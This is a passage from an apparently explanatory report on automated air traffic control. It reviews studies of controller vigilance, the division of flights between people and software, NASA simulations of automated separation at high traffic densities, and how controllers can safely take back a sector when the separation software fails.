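MINIMA did not measure recovery response time either. Each run contained one planned loss of separation between two aircraft and no planned failure of the automation. The radar display did crash five times during the experimental runs, affecting three controllers. The researchers restarted it, usually losing only a few seconds, and treated the crashes as a nuisance because the interruptions woke the controllers up. It would have been useful to know how long those controllers took to reorient themselves in the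 traffic.

*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* probably uses data from the same people as the MINIMA trial, in which case it is not an independent confirmation. The paper describes a test of an EEG vigilance measure on 14 ENAV controllers at the same laboratory. Their average age was 45, with a standard deviation of 7.5 years, exactly as in the MINIMA trial.

Adaptive automation can also take work away from a controller who has too much to do. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* describes a trial with 12 student controllers in Toulouse. The system switched on extra automation mostly when demand was high, and this reduced their mental workload. A controller who has just taken back a full sector would need this kind of help, but it would be available only if the extra tools did not depend on the failed software.

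### Boredom before the failure, fear during it

MINIMA dealt with controllers who were not attentive enough. AUTOPACE, the SESAR project on training, also considered controllers who might be too frightened to work well. According to CORDIS, AUTOPACE focused on en route control.

The project based its psychological model on theories of attention that disagree about how automation affects people. In the classical theory, which Daniel Kahneman published in 1973, a person's arousal depends only on psychological factors such as stress, fatigue and emotion, and automation simplifies the task by doing some of the thinking but doesn't change arousal. Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that attention itself grows and shrinks with demand. As CORDIS summarises their theory, controllers who expect an easy period lower their arousal and become bored or sleepy, while those who fear that the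 automation will fail become stressed and over-aroused. The second group may then become disoriented, overreact or behave erratically.

A controller may be able to handle a sudden takeover if attention capacity is fixed, but not if it shrinks during easy work. In an invented example, a controller might normally have 100 units of attention, use 30 to supervise and need 80 to take over. If capacity stays at 100, the controller has enough attention to take over. If months of easy work have taught the controller to expect little, and capacity has shrunk to 60, the takeover exceeds it until attention recovers. A sector the controller could normally handle could then be too much in the critical first minutes.

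AUTOPACE predicted these effects rather than observing them in controllers dealing with real failures. CORDIS lists its results as an estimate of how controllers' mental work would change, an account of the dangers of being out of the loop and of fearing the automation, and hypotheses about workload. AUTOPACE estimated that controllers would put most of their effort into understanding the traffic and projecting how it would develop. People restored these parts of the picture most slowly after a break, so it seems rather optimistic to assume that supervisors would concentrate on them on a quiet night.

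If the prediction about fear is right, a device like MINIMA's might respond badly to a frightened controller. The device lowered automation when it detected low vigilance and raised it when it detected high vigilance, with no separate category for fear. It might therefore classify a controller who was anxious about a fault as highly vigilant and raise automation, leaving the controller less to do when a little manual work might have helped. Whether fear would produce such readings is unknown, because the MINIMA trial included no planned failure that might have frightened its controllers.

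### Questions about the traffic

Controllers can also practise following the traffic without controlling it. In the 2019 Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, Kim tested a tool that gave supervisors questions to answer about the traffic while a fully automated system ran it. To answer, they had to look at the aircraft and think about what the aircraft were doing. The automation then stopped, and the eight participants had to resolve conflicts by hand.

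Kim staged an automation failure, so this study comes closer than MINIMA to testing whether controllers can take over. The questions significantly reduced the peak in workload shortly after the failure, but they did not clearly make control safer or more efficient. With eight participants, only a large improvement would have been easy to detect, so the tool may have helped more than the results show. Alternatively, participants may have felt less rushed without solving conflicts any sooner, in which case the margin would be no larger.

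The MINIMA researchers used a similar technique for another purpose. To record high vigilance for their calibration, they asked each controller during the first five minutes how many aircraft they were controlling and at what altitude the lower of the aircraft approaching the runway was flying. They then left the controller to relax for the remaining ten minutes. If two spoken questions raise vigilance enough to calibrate a brain–computer interface, a supervisor or colleague who asked such questions at intervals might achieve some of the same effect without electrodes, though no trial has compared questioning with the interface.

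Questions can also distract controllers, since someone who is working out an answer may overlook a conflict elsewhere. Kim asked participants afterwards whether the questions had taken too much of their attention, and suggests that future tools should match their questions to what the controller is already looking at. That would reduce the distraction, but it might also leave controllers unaware of what is happening in the parts of the sector they are neglecting, where a question would help most.

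### Automating some flights completely

The remedies discussed so far leave all the traffic to software and then try to counteract the effect on the supervising controller. Maastricht's approach with ARGOS, which automates basic situations and leaves complex ones to controllers, would prevent some of that effect. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), a Delft dissertation based largely on experiments with Maastricht controllers, makes the fullest case for this approach.

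Like Hendrickx, de Rooij objects to raising the level of automation step by step for every flight. He argues that this brings the familiar problems of supervising automation, sudden peaks in workload and less satisfying work. If highly automated software instead takes only some of the flights, either the controller or the software is responsible for each flight, so it is clear who makes its decisions. The controller also has real work for the whole shift, which reduces the need for invented tasks and scheduled manual periods.

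The difficulty is choosing which flights to delegate to the software. In a first simulator experiment, de Rooij let controllers decide, and most of them ignored the computer's suggestions. Most also rejected a geographical division, in which software ran one sector and the controller another, and preferred to divide flights by how they interacted with each other. In a later experiment, controllers rated the complexity of individual flights added one at a time to snapshots of real traffic. Their ratings differed in detail, but they reliably identified the easiest and hardest flights. The ratings depended mostly on whether a flight might come close to others.

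The most realistic experiment compared an allocation based on such interactions with a simpler one based on traffic flows. Controllers preferred the interaction-based allocation, which was slightly more efficient. De Rooij also concluded that the software must be able to give the same instructions as controllers and have the same information about agreements with neighbouring sectors. Otherwise there will be too many mixed conflicts, in which the controller handles one aircraft and the software handles the other.

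In the earlier example of a sector with 23 flights, the controller handled eight and the software 15. Of the 253 possible pairs of flights, 28 are between two of the controller's, 105 are between two of the software's, and 120 are mixed. If the flights were allocated at random, nearly half of all potential conflicts would therefore involve one flight handled by the controller and one handled by the software. Allocating flights that interact to the same side reduces the number of these mixed conflicts.

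Giving the software only flights that are unlikely to come near others should also make a failure easier to handle, because those flights will tend to leave more time before the first loss of separation. The controller is already handling the difficult flights, is used to the radio and has been making decisions all shift. This makes it the most promising of the remedies, although de Rooij was studying how to divide traffic between controllers and software, not how controllers can take it back.

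The benefit covers only part of the sector. A controller who handles eight of 23 aircraft resolves conflicts among 28 of the 253 pairs, and gives some attention to pairs that include one aircraft handled by the software. The controller may treat the other 15 aircraft as little more than background, and could give them less attention than someone with nothing else to do would. The benefit would also shrink as engineers improved the software. Each year the software could handle slightly more complex flights, until the controller had three aircraft instead of eight, and then one. To preserve the benefit, managers would have to reserve a minimum share of flights for people, and keep to it even when the software could handle more.

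### False readings, frequent switching and invented work

Adaptive automation depends on measuring a controller's attention correctly. Berberian and colleagues report that, in a preliminary test on five controllers, their classifier distinguished the first five minutes of a 20-minute run from the last five with 82 percent accuracy and a standard deviation of 15 points. They assumed that controllers were vigilant at the start and less so at the end, which is plausible on average, but some may have stayed alert throughout. They also chose the brain signals partly because these changed over the same run on which they then tested the classifier, so the 82 percent is probably too high.

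Even at 82 percent accuracy, many warnings would be false. Suppose a controller is attentive at 80 out of 100 checks and inattentive at the other 20, and the classifier is equally accurate for both. It would flag about 16 of the inattentive checks and miss about four. It would also flag about 14 of the attentive ones, so nearly half its warnings would be wrong. False warnings give unnecessary work to controllers who are coping well, and a few each shift might be enough to make them distrust the device. When the classifier misses an inattentive controller, that controller goes without a warning for at least another five minutes.

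Because the checks are five minutes apart, a controller whose attention lapsed just after one could remain inattentive for almost five minutes before the system reacted, longer than the three minutes available in the earlier example. Checking every minute would shorten the delay, but each classification would use two scores instead of ten and would probably be less reliable.

More frequent checks would also let the automation change level more often. In a 45-minute run with five-minute checks, it can change up to eight times. Each reduction hands some work back to the controller, who then has to establish which aircraft and tasks are now theirs. If that takes 30 seconds each time, eight changes take four minutes, and if the automation failed during one of them, the controller would be unsure who was doing what. Designers could require a minimum time between changes, or let controllers finish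 with an aircraft before its status changed. De Rooij's approach needs the fewest switches if each flight keeps the same controller, human or software, until it leaves the sector.

The tasks also have to be relevant to the traffic. MINIMA's designers allowed for giving controllers additional tasks as well as returning automated ones. Additional work that has no bearing on the traffic keeps controllers busy but leaves them no better prepared to take over. People also quickly notice when work is pointless, and then do it without much thought.

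The National Research Council argued that automation should compensate for human weaknesses and make use of human strengths. By that standard, controllers should get conflicts to solve rather than more aircraft to watch. But if the software solves conflicts better than controllers do, each conflict it hands over makes the service slightly worse on a normal day. A device that returned this work when a controller was least attentive would tend to make the service worse still.

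### How much time engagement can save

The earlier calculation for the model sector gives a rough upper limit on what engagement could achieve. In that sector, a controller took two minutes to notice the failure and rebuild a mental picture of the traffic, and one more to solve the first conflict. If engagement cut the two minutes to 30 seconds, a far larger improvement than any of these studies has shown, the recovery response time would fall from three minutes to a minute and a half.

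| Aircraft | Chance of a loss of separation before a 3-minute recovery | Before a 1.5-minute recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 41% | 23% |
| 30 | 89% | 66% |
| 45 | 99% | 92% |

With 15 or 30 aircraft, engagement would prevent an early loss of separation in roughly a fifth of failures. Whether that justifies the extra manual work depends on how often failures happen. If the software stopped once in 50,000 hours of operation, engagement would prevent one such early loss in about 250,000 hours. On this count alone, the manual work would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than one extra loss in that time. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of engagement, because a failure in a full sector could lead to several losses and manual work also preserves skill. But it shows why MINIMA's unfavourable separation figures deserve a proper test.

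With 45 aircraft, keeping the controller engaged makes hardly any difference, because it shortens the start of the recovery but doesn't reduce the work that follows. In this model, 36 aircraft already produce 63 conflicts an hour, and each takes a minute to solve, so even a controller who understood the traffic perfectly at the moment of failure would fall behind.

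## Traffic densities that people cannot control by hand

The earlier figures for sectors with 30 or 45 aircraft came from a formula and an imaginary block of airspace. Between 2007 and 2012, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California had people work simulated traffic of about that density. They were mainly testing whether software could keep the aircraft apart, but in some runs people made the decisions. Those runs are the best available measure of how much traffic a controller could take back.

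NASA chose such heavy traffic because of growth forecasts. Homola (2008), in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, cites an estimate that American air traffic would triple by 2025. A few years later the FAA expected much slower growth, with about 25 percent more aircraft at its en route centers by 2020 and over 50 percent more by 2030, according to Prevot, Mercer and colleagues in *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*. Prevot and colleagues thought it unclear whether the whole country would ever need double or triple the capacity. But extra capacity in even a few places would help, because traffic managers would hold fewer departures on the ground.

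### How the Advanced Airspace Concept divides the work

Heinz Erzberger of Ames proposed the Advanced Airspace Concept in 2001, in which software on the ground finds conflicts and resolves most of them without a controller's approval. This is roughly step 7 on the National Research Council's ten-step scale, since the software acts and then shows the controller what it has done.

The main program, the Autoresolver, deals with conflicts between about two and 20 minutes ahead. It works through each one in a loop:

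1. It classifies the conflict (one aircraft level and the other climbing, for example), chooses which aircraft to move and ranks the possible manoeuvres.
2. It sketches a simple path for the manoeuvre at the top of the list.
3. It calculates the full path, allowing for the weather and the aircraft's performance. If the aircraft could not fly that path, it goes on to the next manoeuvre.
4. It checks the path against the other traffic. If the path fails to solve the conflict or creates a new one, it again tries the next manoeuvre.

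The version NASA tested in 2007 tried turns first, then climbs and finally descents. It usually moved a cruising aircraft out of the way of an arriving or departing one. Each solution is a complete path that returns the aircraft to its original route. The software sends it by data link, and the crew loads it into the flight management system, the onboard computer that guides the aircraft.

Pilots need time to review and load a new path, so the Autoresolver is unsuitable for urgent conflicts. A second program, the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE), handles conflicts less than three minutes away. It calculates a new heading for one or both aircraft, and in the 2010 simulation it sent the heading automatically when two minutes remained. The turn should keep the aircraft clear of others for a few minutes, but it leaves the aircraft off its route, without a path to its destination.

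If both programs stopped, an aircraft that had loaded an Autoresolver path would return to its route by itself. But one that had just made a TSAFE turn would hold its new heading until a controller gave it another instruction, and the controller might not know why it had turned.

Controllers in this concept supervise the software and deal with exceptions. The software refers a conflict to them when it can find no solution, or none within preset limits. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) describes a version in which the software could not turn an aircraft by more than 31 degrees or change its altitude by more than 2,200 feet without involving the controller. Controllers also route aircraft around storms, keep arrivals on schedule and speak to aircraft that lack data link.

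Controllers would therefore get some practice at solving conflicts, mostly awkward ones, but hardly any at finding them. The concept also does not rely on controllers to catch what the software misses, since Prevot and colleagues make the automation the safety net in dire situations. TSAFE backs up the Autoresolver, and a controller would have to replace both only if they failed together.

### People and software at one, two and three times the traffic

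In the summer of 2007, Homola tested nine people on simulated traffic over the central United States. Four were retired controllers with more than 20 years' experience, four were pilots who had recently graduated from a university aviation programme, and one was preparing to apply for controller training. Each worked alone on two sectors, which together held about 30 aircraft at the 1x level (15 per sector), 60 at 2x and 90 at 3x.

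In the manual runs, software found the conflicts and participants solved them with a planning tool that let them test a new path before sending it. In the interactive runs, they could also ask the Autoresolver for a solution and then accept, change or reject it. Homola then ran the same traffic with the Autoresolver working alone. Participants worked for 30 minutes in each run and rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes.

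| Traffic | Who resolved conflicts | Losses of separation per run | Total delay (minutes) | Average delay per clearance (seconds) | Average workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | Person | 0.06 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 1x | Person with Autoresolver | 0.06 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 1.01 |
| 1x | Autoresolver alone | 0 | 1.0 | 16.0 | – |
| 2x | Person | 1.81 | 48.5 | 70.5 | 2.57 |
| 2x | Person with Autoresolver | 0.56 | 29.5 | 35.3 | 2.06 |
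| 2x | Autoresolver alone | 1.00 | 36.3 | 46.8 | – |
| 3x | Person | 28.19 | 65.9 | 80.6 | 5.12 |
| 3x | Person with Autoresolver | 4.13 | 57.9 | 37.0 | 2.88 |
| 3x | Autoresolver alone | 3.50 | 59.5 | 45.4 | – |

At 3x traffic, participants working manually lost separation almost once a minute. At 2x they lost it about once every 17 minutes, which no air traffic service could accept. Yet their average workload rating at 2x was still below the middle of the scale, so moderate workload ratings are poor evidence that controllers can manage traffic safely by hand. The Autoresolver significantly reduced losses of separation at both levels. Its effect on total delay was not statistically significant, and the small time saving in the 1x manual runs came partly from shortcuts that some participants gave aircraft for reasons unrelated to conflicts.

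The average of 28 losses at 3x probably understates the difficulty. Participants could stop if they felt overwhelmed, and they did so four times, all in manual runs at 3x. One retired controller gave up in both attempts, so Homola excluded that person from most of the analysis, including the average. Participants later rated their peak workload in the 3x manual runs at 6.94 out of 7.

Homola scripted the conflicts to increase with the square of the traffic, in line with the pair counts described earlier. There were about eight conflicts in half an hour at 1x, 32 at 2x, and 61 or 73 at 3x, depending on the scenario. On average, a new conflict came up about every 56 seconds at 2x and every 27 seconds at 3x.

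Dividing the total delay by the average delay per clearance gives a rough count of the clearances people sent. By this estimate, they sent 41 in a manual run at 2x and 49 at 3x, although the number of conflicts doubled. About one clearance every 37 seconds seems to have been close to their limit.

This is faster than the one minute per conflict assumed for the model sector. If each clearance solved a conflict, a controller there could almost keep up with 45 aircraft, which produce 99 conflicts an hour. But Homola's participants only resolved conflicts. They didn't search for them, speak to pilots or accept aircraft from other sectors. In an earlier NASA study that included many of a controller's normal tasks, people at the same 1x traffic level rated their workload at nearly 4 out of 7, while Homola's participants rarely rated theirs above 1.

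The interactive runs had far fewer losses, but it is doubtful that the participants were still deciding much. At 3x they used the Autoresolver for 96 percent of their attempted solutions and modified only 3 percent. They also rated its solutions as less acceptable than at lower traffic levels, so they were probably accepting them because they had no time for anything else. They attempted about 109 solutions in 30 minutes, or one every 17 seconds. A person who approves solutions at that speed can't learn much about the traffic, and would not be much better prepared for a failure than someone who had only watched.

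The Autoresolver alone was not safe enough either. Aircraft lost separation 3.5 times per run at 3x, although the test did not include TSAFE. In 2008, NASA ran simulations at 2x and 3x that included short-notice conflicts and unexpected events. Homola and colleagues report that the main software resolved 98 percent of its conflicts, but only 75 percent of the short-notice conflicts ended without a loss of separation. The 75 percent figure combines runs with and without TSAFE, so it does not show how well controllers coped without it.

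### Long shifts in very full sectors

For its 2010 simulation, NASA built two control rooms with eight sectors between them and ran traffic through them for three hours on each of four afternoons. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, 2011) reports that fifteen active and recently retired controllers and supervisors took part. Twelve controllers took turns at the eight positions, working for an hour at a time with half-hour breaks. Unlike most simulations, these runs were long enough for boredom, fatigue and shift changes to have some effect.

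The Autoresolver and TSAFE separated the aircraft, and the controllers handled the exceptions. Each three-hour scenario had either 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft. The FAA's alert threshold for these sectors was at most 18 aircraft. The average sector held between 19 and 29 at a time, depending on the hour and the scenario. Some sectors held 40 to 50 for sustained periods, and the busiest reached 62.

Workload rose with storms and with metering (delivering arrivals to a fixed point at a scheduled time), not with the number of aircraft. On a scale from 1 to 7, controllers rated their mental workload at 4.75 with storms and 3.67 without. After quiet periods, some called the work "dull and boring", even though they were supervising more aircraft than they could have controlled by hand.

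If the software stopped, each aircraft would suddenly need some of the controller's time again. A controller who has been comfortable with 50 aircraft in clear weather does not know from that experience how many they could separate without the software. Supervisors also could not judge from the current workload which sectors would be hardest to take back.

### The conflicts that came at short notice

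If nobody had acted, the 2010 traffic would have produced 1,450 losses of separation. There were 42, and in 34 of them the aircraft came within 4.5 nautical miles of each other. That is a large reduction, but it is still one loss for every 2.3 hours that a controller spent at a sector. Prevot and colleagues reviewed recordings of each loss and allowed for more than one cause per loss.

| Cause | Share of the 42 losses (percent) |
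|---|---|
| The software found the conflict at the last minute or not at all | 64 |
| An aircraft that TSAFE had turned met another one | 24 |
| The planned solution was inadequate | 19 |
| The controller and the software sent solutions that clashed | 12 |
| The controller made an error of judgement | 12 |
| A person playing the pilots made a mistake | 5 |

In 33 of the 42 losses, at least one aircraft was climbing or descending. Software predicts these paths less accurately than level flight, so it may detect a conflict with little time left. Controllers then lost time trying one altitude after another until they found a safe one to issue. NASA's engineers later built a menu that showed at a glance which altitudes were free.

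The solutions clashed because the controller and the software could both act on the same conflict. If the software stopped completely, this problem would disappear, but the late conflicts would remain. Aircraft would still climb and descend into each other's paths, and the controller would have to predict this without the software, which had often predicted it too late.

Of the 42 losses, 13 occurred in the first ten minutes or last three minutes of a controller's shift. Those minutes make up 22 percent of an hour, so about nine losses would have fallen in them if losses were spread evenly. The difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that controllers had trouble taking over a full sector even with a briefing.

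The number of aircraft had no clear effect on losses of separation. Sectors averaged about 27 aircraft in the ten minutes before a loss and 24 over all the runs. One would hope for this result when software keeps the aircraft apart. In Homola's manual runs, by contrast, tripling the traffic produced hundreds of times as many losses.

### Between today's tools and full automation

In August 2012, NASA tested four stages on the way to automatic separation, using five sectors of the Cleveland center. Traffic and automation both increased with each stage (Mercer, Homola and colleagues, *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*). The controllers were FAA front-line managers, and they did most of a controller's normal work.

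| Stage | Alert threshold (aircraft per sector) | Aircraft with data link (percent) | Who resolved conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | 0 | Controller, with a list of predicted conflicts |
| Minimum | 22 | 25 | Controller, with a planning tool |
| Moderate | 27 | 50 | Controller, with suggestions from the Autoresolver and TSAFE |
| Maximum | 36 | 100 | Software, with exceptions for the controller |

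Controllers worked six 40-minute runs at each stage. Of the 25 losses of separation, 15 occurred at the Moderate stage. The Maximum stage had no more losses than the Baseline stage, although it had twice the traffic. Controllers also found the Moderate operation the least acceptable and judged it unsafe in two fifths of their ratings.

The Moderate stage is the most informative of the four about a takeover, because controllers were still responsible for separating aircraft, with 50% more traffic than today. Even with very good tools, they could not reliably keep the aircraft apart. All of them had professional experience, unlike most of Homola's participants. This evidence suggests that a sector with 27 aircraft may already be too full for a controller to work safely, even with software that finds conflicts and suggests solutions.

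The traffic may not have been the only reason. Only half the aircraft had data link, so controllers had to treat the two halves differently, and they were using some of the tools for the first time. Mercer and colleagues suspect that controllers' own clearances created some of the extra conflicts. Unfamiliar airspace is a less likely cause, because the stages were tested in a fixed order and controllers had already worked the same sectors for several days before the Moderate stage.

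Controllers rated their own situation awareness highest at the Maximum stage, when the software did the most. This seems to contradict the experiments in which people who only monitored traffic knew less about it. The rating combined three questions: how well controllers understood the situation, how much more information they could take in, and how much attention the situation demanded. The last two largely measure spare capacity, so an easy shift would raise the score even if the controller knew little about the traffic.

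### Resolving a conflict that somebody else has found

People may take longer to solve conflicts even when software still finds them. NASA examined this in May 2015 with eight retired controllers, each working the same simulated sector alone. The sector held up to 18 aircraft in some runs and up to 22 in others. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues compared runs in which the controllers searched for conflicts themselves with runs in which software did it for them.

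In the second kind of run, the display hid all the traffic until the software detected a conflict. The whole sector then appeared at once, with the two conflicting aircraft highlighted. NASA never meant this for real use, but it resembles a sudden takeover in one respect, since the controller had to make sense of a full sector without having watched the traffic build up.

| Traffic | Resolved within 30 seconds when software found the conflict (percent) | When the controller found it (percent) |
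|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 aircraft | 46 | 56 |
| Up to 22 aircraft | 51 | 64 |

The controllers were slower when an aircraft was climbing or descending. In those cases, they resolved 36 percent of conflicts within 30 seconds when the software had found the conflict, and 43 percent when they had found it themselves.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of searching. Controllers who found a conflict themselves had to press a key when they did, and any who pressed it late appeared faster than they were. In the other runs, labels often overlapped when the traffic appeared, and controllers may have had to move them before they could act. The study also varied run length, but *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task* reports no results for this, so it does not show whether the delay grows over a long shift.

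The absolute times are perhaps more useful than the difference. About half the time, an experienced controller needed more than 30 seconds to deal with a single highlighted conflict in a sector with today's traffic. At the 3x traffic level in Homola's experiment, the next conflict would have come up within those 30 seconds.

### What remains on the screen when the software stops

None of these papers on NASA's simulations describes a run in which the separation software stopped completely at 2x or 3x. Homola lists recovery from failure as a topic for future research. The nearest evidence is therefore the manual runs from 2007, in which participants still had much of the support that a real failure could remove. The table assumes that the software fails completely but radar and voice radio keep working.

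| Task | In the 2007 manual runs | After a complete failure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding conflicts | Software found them up to 12 minutes ahead | The controller has to find them |
| Deciding which is most urgent | A list and colours showed the time left | The controller has to estimate it |
| Checking a solution | A planning tool let participants test it | The controller has to judge by eye |
| Sending it | Data link | Voice, if data link has failed too |
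| Other work | None | Pilots' requests, storms and transfers between sectors |

The manual results are thus an upper limit on what the same people could have done after a total failure. Working controllers might do better than Homola's mixed group, in which most had never held the job. But they would start from a worse position. Homola's participants had been resolving conflicts from the first minute and expected to continue, while controllers who had been supervising the automation would first have to rebuild their mental picture of the traffic.

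The display would make this harder. A controller's screen today shows a label beside every aircraft with its call sign, altitude and speed. At 3x, the labels cover one another. Homola judged that people using such a screen would spend nearly all their time moving labels aside and would find most conflicts almost impossible to resolve. For the experiment, NASA shrank the labels of aircraft not in conflict and dimmed them until they nearly blended into the background. Aircraft in conflict appeared in white, yellow or orange, depending on how much time was left.

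The 2010 display showed slightly more information. Aircraft that the software managed inside the sector were brighter than those outside it, and each appeared as a small arrowhead with its altitude. A full label appeared only in an urgent conflict or when the controller asked for it. Both designs suit a supervisor well because they direct attention to the few aircraft that need it, but they depend on the software to identify those aircraft.

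If conflict detection stopped without an alarm, no aircraft would change colour, and a controller who had learned to respond to colour could mistake the failure for a quiet period. With an alarm, the controller would know that any dim aircraft might be in conflict, but could tell little from the screen about which ones were.

The controller could then open the labels one by one. At four seconds per aircraft, as assumed earlier, this would take three minutes for 45 aircraft and just over four for the 62 in the busiest sector of 2010. Opening them all at once would be quicker but would bring back the overlapping labels that NASA had redesigned the screen to avoid. No display layout can make 62 aircraft manageable for one person. If the limit for manual work is 18, the manual capacity share in that sector would be 29 percent, and the controller would have 44 aircraft too many.

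## Handing traffic back: partial failures, time buffers and emptying a sector

A controller who could not handle 45 aircraft manually might still manage the 15 that remain after the others leave the sector. A handback can therefore succeed even where the manual capacity share is low, as long as traffic falls quickly and something keeps the aircraft apart in the meantime.

Engineers use the term graceful degradation when a system loses its functions in steps and remains safe after each one. A brittle system works normally until it suddenly breaks. In *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, Edwards and Lee adopt a definition that suits air traffic well, under which the system must keep meeting its safety requirements during a failure until demand has fallen to what the weakened system can handle.

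Edwards and Lee also cite a stricter rule, that automation must not stop working in conditions that exceed what people can do. An autopilot breaks this rule if it disconnects because a situation is too difficult for its algorithms, leaving pilots who may not know what is happening with an aircraft that is probably uncontrollable. Separation software that stopped with 45 aircraft in the sector would break it too, unless the traffic stayed safe until most of them had left.

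### The order of a handback

Suppose that the separation software stops completely while radar and voice radio keep working. A handback would probably run as follows:

1. An alarm sounds, and the display shows which functions have stopped.
2. The aircraft continue along the last trajectories that the software cleared.
3. Neighbouring sectors and traffic managers stop the inflow.
4. The controller resolves the most urgent conflicts.
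5. The controller passes aircraft on to the next sectors as they reach the boundary.
6. Managers split the sector if they have qualified controllers for the extra positions.
7. Once people can work the remaining traffic by hand, managers let aircraft in again at a reduced rate.

Some of these steps overlap. Aircraft have to stop entering the sector immediately, just when the controller is busiest, so it would help if the alarm also went automatically to the neighbouring sectors and the traffic managers.

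Air traffic services already have a similar procedure for a complete loss of ground radio. Diedrich summarises the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules for it in *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren hoher Automatisierungsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, a student thesis published by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in January 2026. The controller immediately alerts all adjacent sectors, whose controllers help to separate the aircraft and guide them out of the affected sector. Those controllers also hold or reroute other flights until normal service resumes. The procedure relies on the adjacent sectors having working equipment and room for the extra aircraft.

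The thesis is mainly about returning aircraft to a human controller from DLR's "digital controller", an experimental AI system for upper airspace. In this design, the software starts a handback when it reaches its limits and must always give the reason. The human controller can also take an aircraft back at any time.

Diedrich asked a small group of air traffic experts to compare mock-ups of this process. For a conflict the software could not solve, half of the eight who responded wanted to receive both aircraft together, since a controller with only one has only half the problem. Half also found a countdown on the display satisfactory. One pointed out that its designers would have to define what happens at zero, such as a collision, a loss of separation or the automatic transfer of the aircraft. A controller who misread the countdown could think there was more time to act than there was.

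### The time buffer

The time buffer is the period after a failure in which the aircraft stay apart without new instructions. It exists only if the software has been issuing trajectories that are conflict-free for some minutes ahead. EUROCONTROL designed ARGOS, the Maastricht prototype, on this principle. According to a description that Diedrich quotes, if an aircraft loses data link or fails to carry out a clearance within two minutes, the traffic should stay safe "for a certain period" while the controller returns to the task.

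Diedrich estimated how much warning a controller needs to resolve one conflict, using average times from earlier studies.

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Controller reacts to the warning | 3.1 |
| Controller decides what to do | 2.0 |
| Controller speaks to the pilot | 10.85 |
| Pilot responds and aircraft completes the manoeuvre | 151.3 |
| Margin, so that a separate short-term conflict alert stays in reserve | 120 |
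| Total | 287.25 |

The total is nearly five minutes, but two of the figures are doubtful. The two-second decision time comes from the low end of a mathematical estimate published in 1972. Controllers in NASA's 2015 study often spent more than 30 seconds on a single highlighted conflict. Allowing 30 seconds for the decision raises the total to 315 seconds.

On the other hand, the manoeuvre time may be too long because it averages changes of altitude, speed and heading. Changes of heading took only 69 seconds on average, and two aircraft start to move apart before a turn is complete. With a turn, Diedrich's total would fall to 205 seconds. These figures are all averages, and manoeuvre times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 98 seconds. Diedrich describes the result as an estimate that still needs validation.

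The short-term conflict alert typically sounds 90 to 120 seconds before a conflict. With the reaction times Diedrich assumes, a controller would need 85 seconds to complete an average turn and 192 seconds to complete an average change of altitude. If the alert kept working after the separation software stopped, it would therefore typically leave enough time for an average turn but not for an average change of altitude. This makes it a useful last defence but a poor substitute for a buffer of several minutes.

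### What shortens the buffer

The buffer starts when the software last checked the traffic, which may be earlier than the alarm. If the software froze a minute before anybody noticed, an eight-minute buffer has only seven minutes left. The display should therefore show the time of the last successful check. Some of Diedrich's experts similarly asked to see the age of the data behind each proposed solution.

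Errors in the forecast wind also reduce the buffer. The ARGOS requirement of 8 nautical miles at eight minutes ahead is 3 miles more than the separation minimum. If one aircraft flies 10 knots faster than predicted and another flies 10 knots slower, each will be 1.3 nautical miles from its predicted position after eight minutes. At worst, the two errors together use up 2.7 of the 3 extra miles.

Climbs and descents are harder to predict, as NASA's 2010 simulation showed. After four minutes, an aircraft that climbs at 1,500 feet a minute instead of the predicted 2,000 will be 2,000 feet too low, twice the vertical separation minimum. A safe design might therefore give such aircraft more room, or clear them only to levels that will be free however fast or slowly they climb.

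Pilots who are slow to respond to clearances create another uncertainty. If the software sent a clearance just before it failed, the controller may not know whether the crew has accepted it. An aircraft at 480 knots covers 16 nautical miles in the two minutes that ARGOS allows for a response. The controller has to ask the pilot or watch for the turn, and until then cannot rely on either the old trajectory or the new one.

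Storms can remove the time buffer for some aircraft. A pilot who flies around a thunderstorm leaves the trajectory that the software checked, and the controller has to guess when the aircraft will return to it. If the failure happens during a storm, several aircraft may already be off their trajectories.

A longer buffer also gives the software more conflicts to solve on normal days. In the random-traffic model described earlier, the number of conflicts is proportional to the required horizontal separation, so raising it from 5 to 8 nautical miles produces 60 percent more conflicts. Computers can easily do the extra calculation, but aircraft have to make more turns and level changes, and in very dense traffic there may be no room for these maneuvers.

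### Emptying the sector

Suppose that 45 aircraft are spread evenly through a sector that takes 12 minutes to cross. In normal operation, 3.75 aircraft enter and 3.75 leave every minute. If the inflow stops at the moment of failure and the neighbouring sectors accept all departing aircraft, then after t minutes

aircraft remaining = 45 × (1 − t ÷ 12)

so 15 are left after eight minutes. The general rule is

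time to reach the manual level = crossing time × (1 − manual capacity share).

The manual capacity share here is one third. If it were one half, the sector would need six minutes. The sector would be empty after one crossing time, however crowded it was.

Emptying the sector also reduces the controller's work. In the random-traffic model, 45 aircraft would produce about 13 conflicts in eight minutes if they all stayed in the sector. If traffic fell steadily to 15 aircraft over that time, there would be about six. If the eight-minute buffer held, none of these conflicts would occur, and the controller would have 15 aircraft and a conflict roughly every six minutes once it ended.

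In practice the inflow cannot stop at once. Aircraft close to the boundary have to go somewhere, and the neighbouring controllers need time to turn them or put them into holding patterns. Stopping departures takes longer to have any effect, because it does nothing about aircraft already in the air. Until the inflow stops, the sector stays full while the buffer runs down. For a graceful handback, therefore,

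time buffer ≥ delay in stopping the inflow + crossing time × (1 − manual capacity share).

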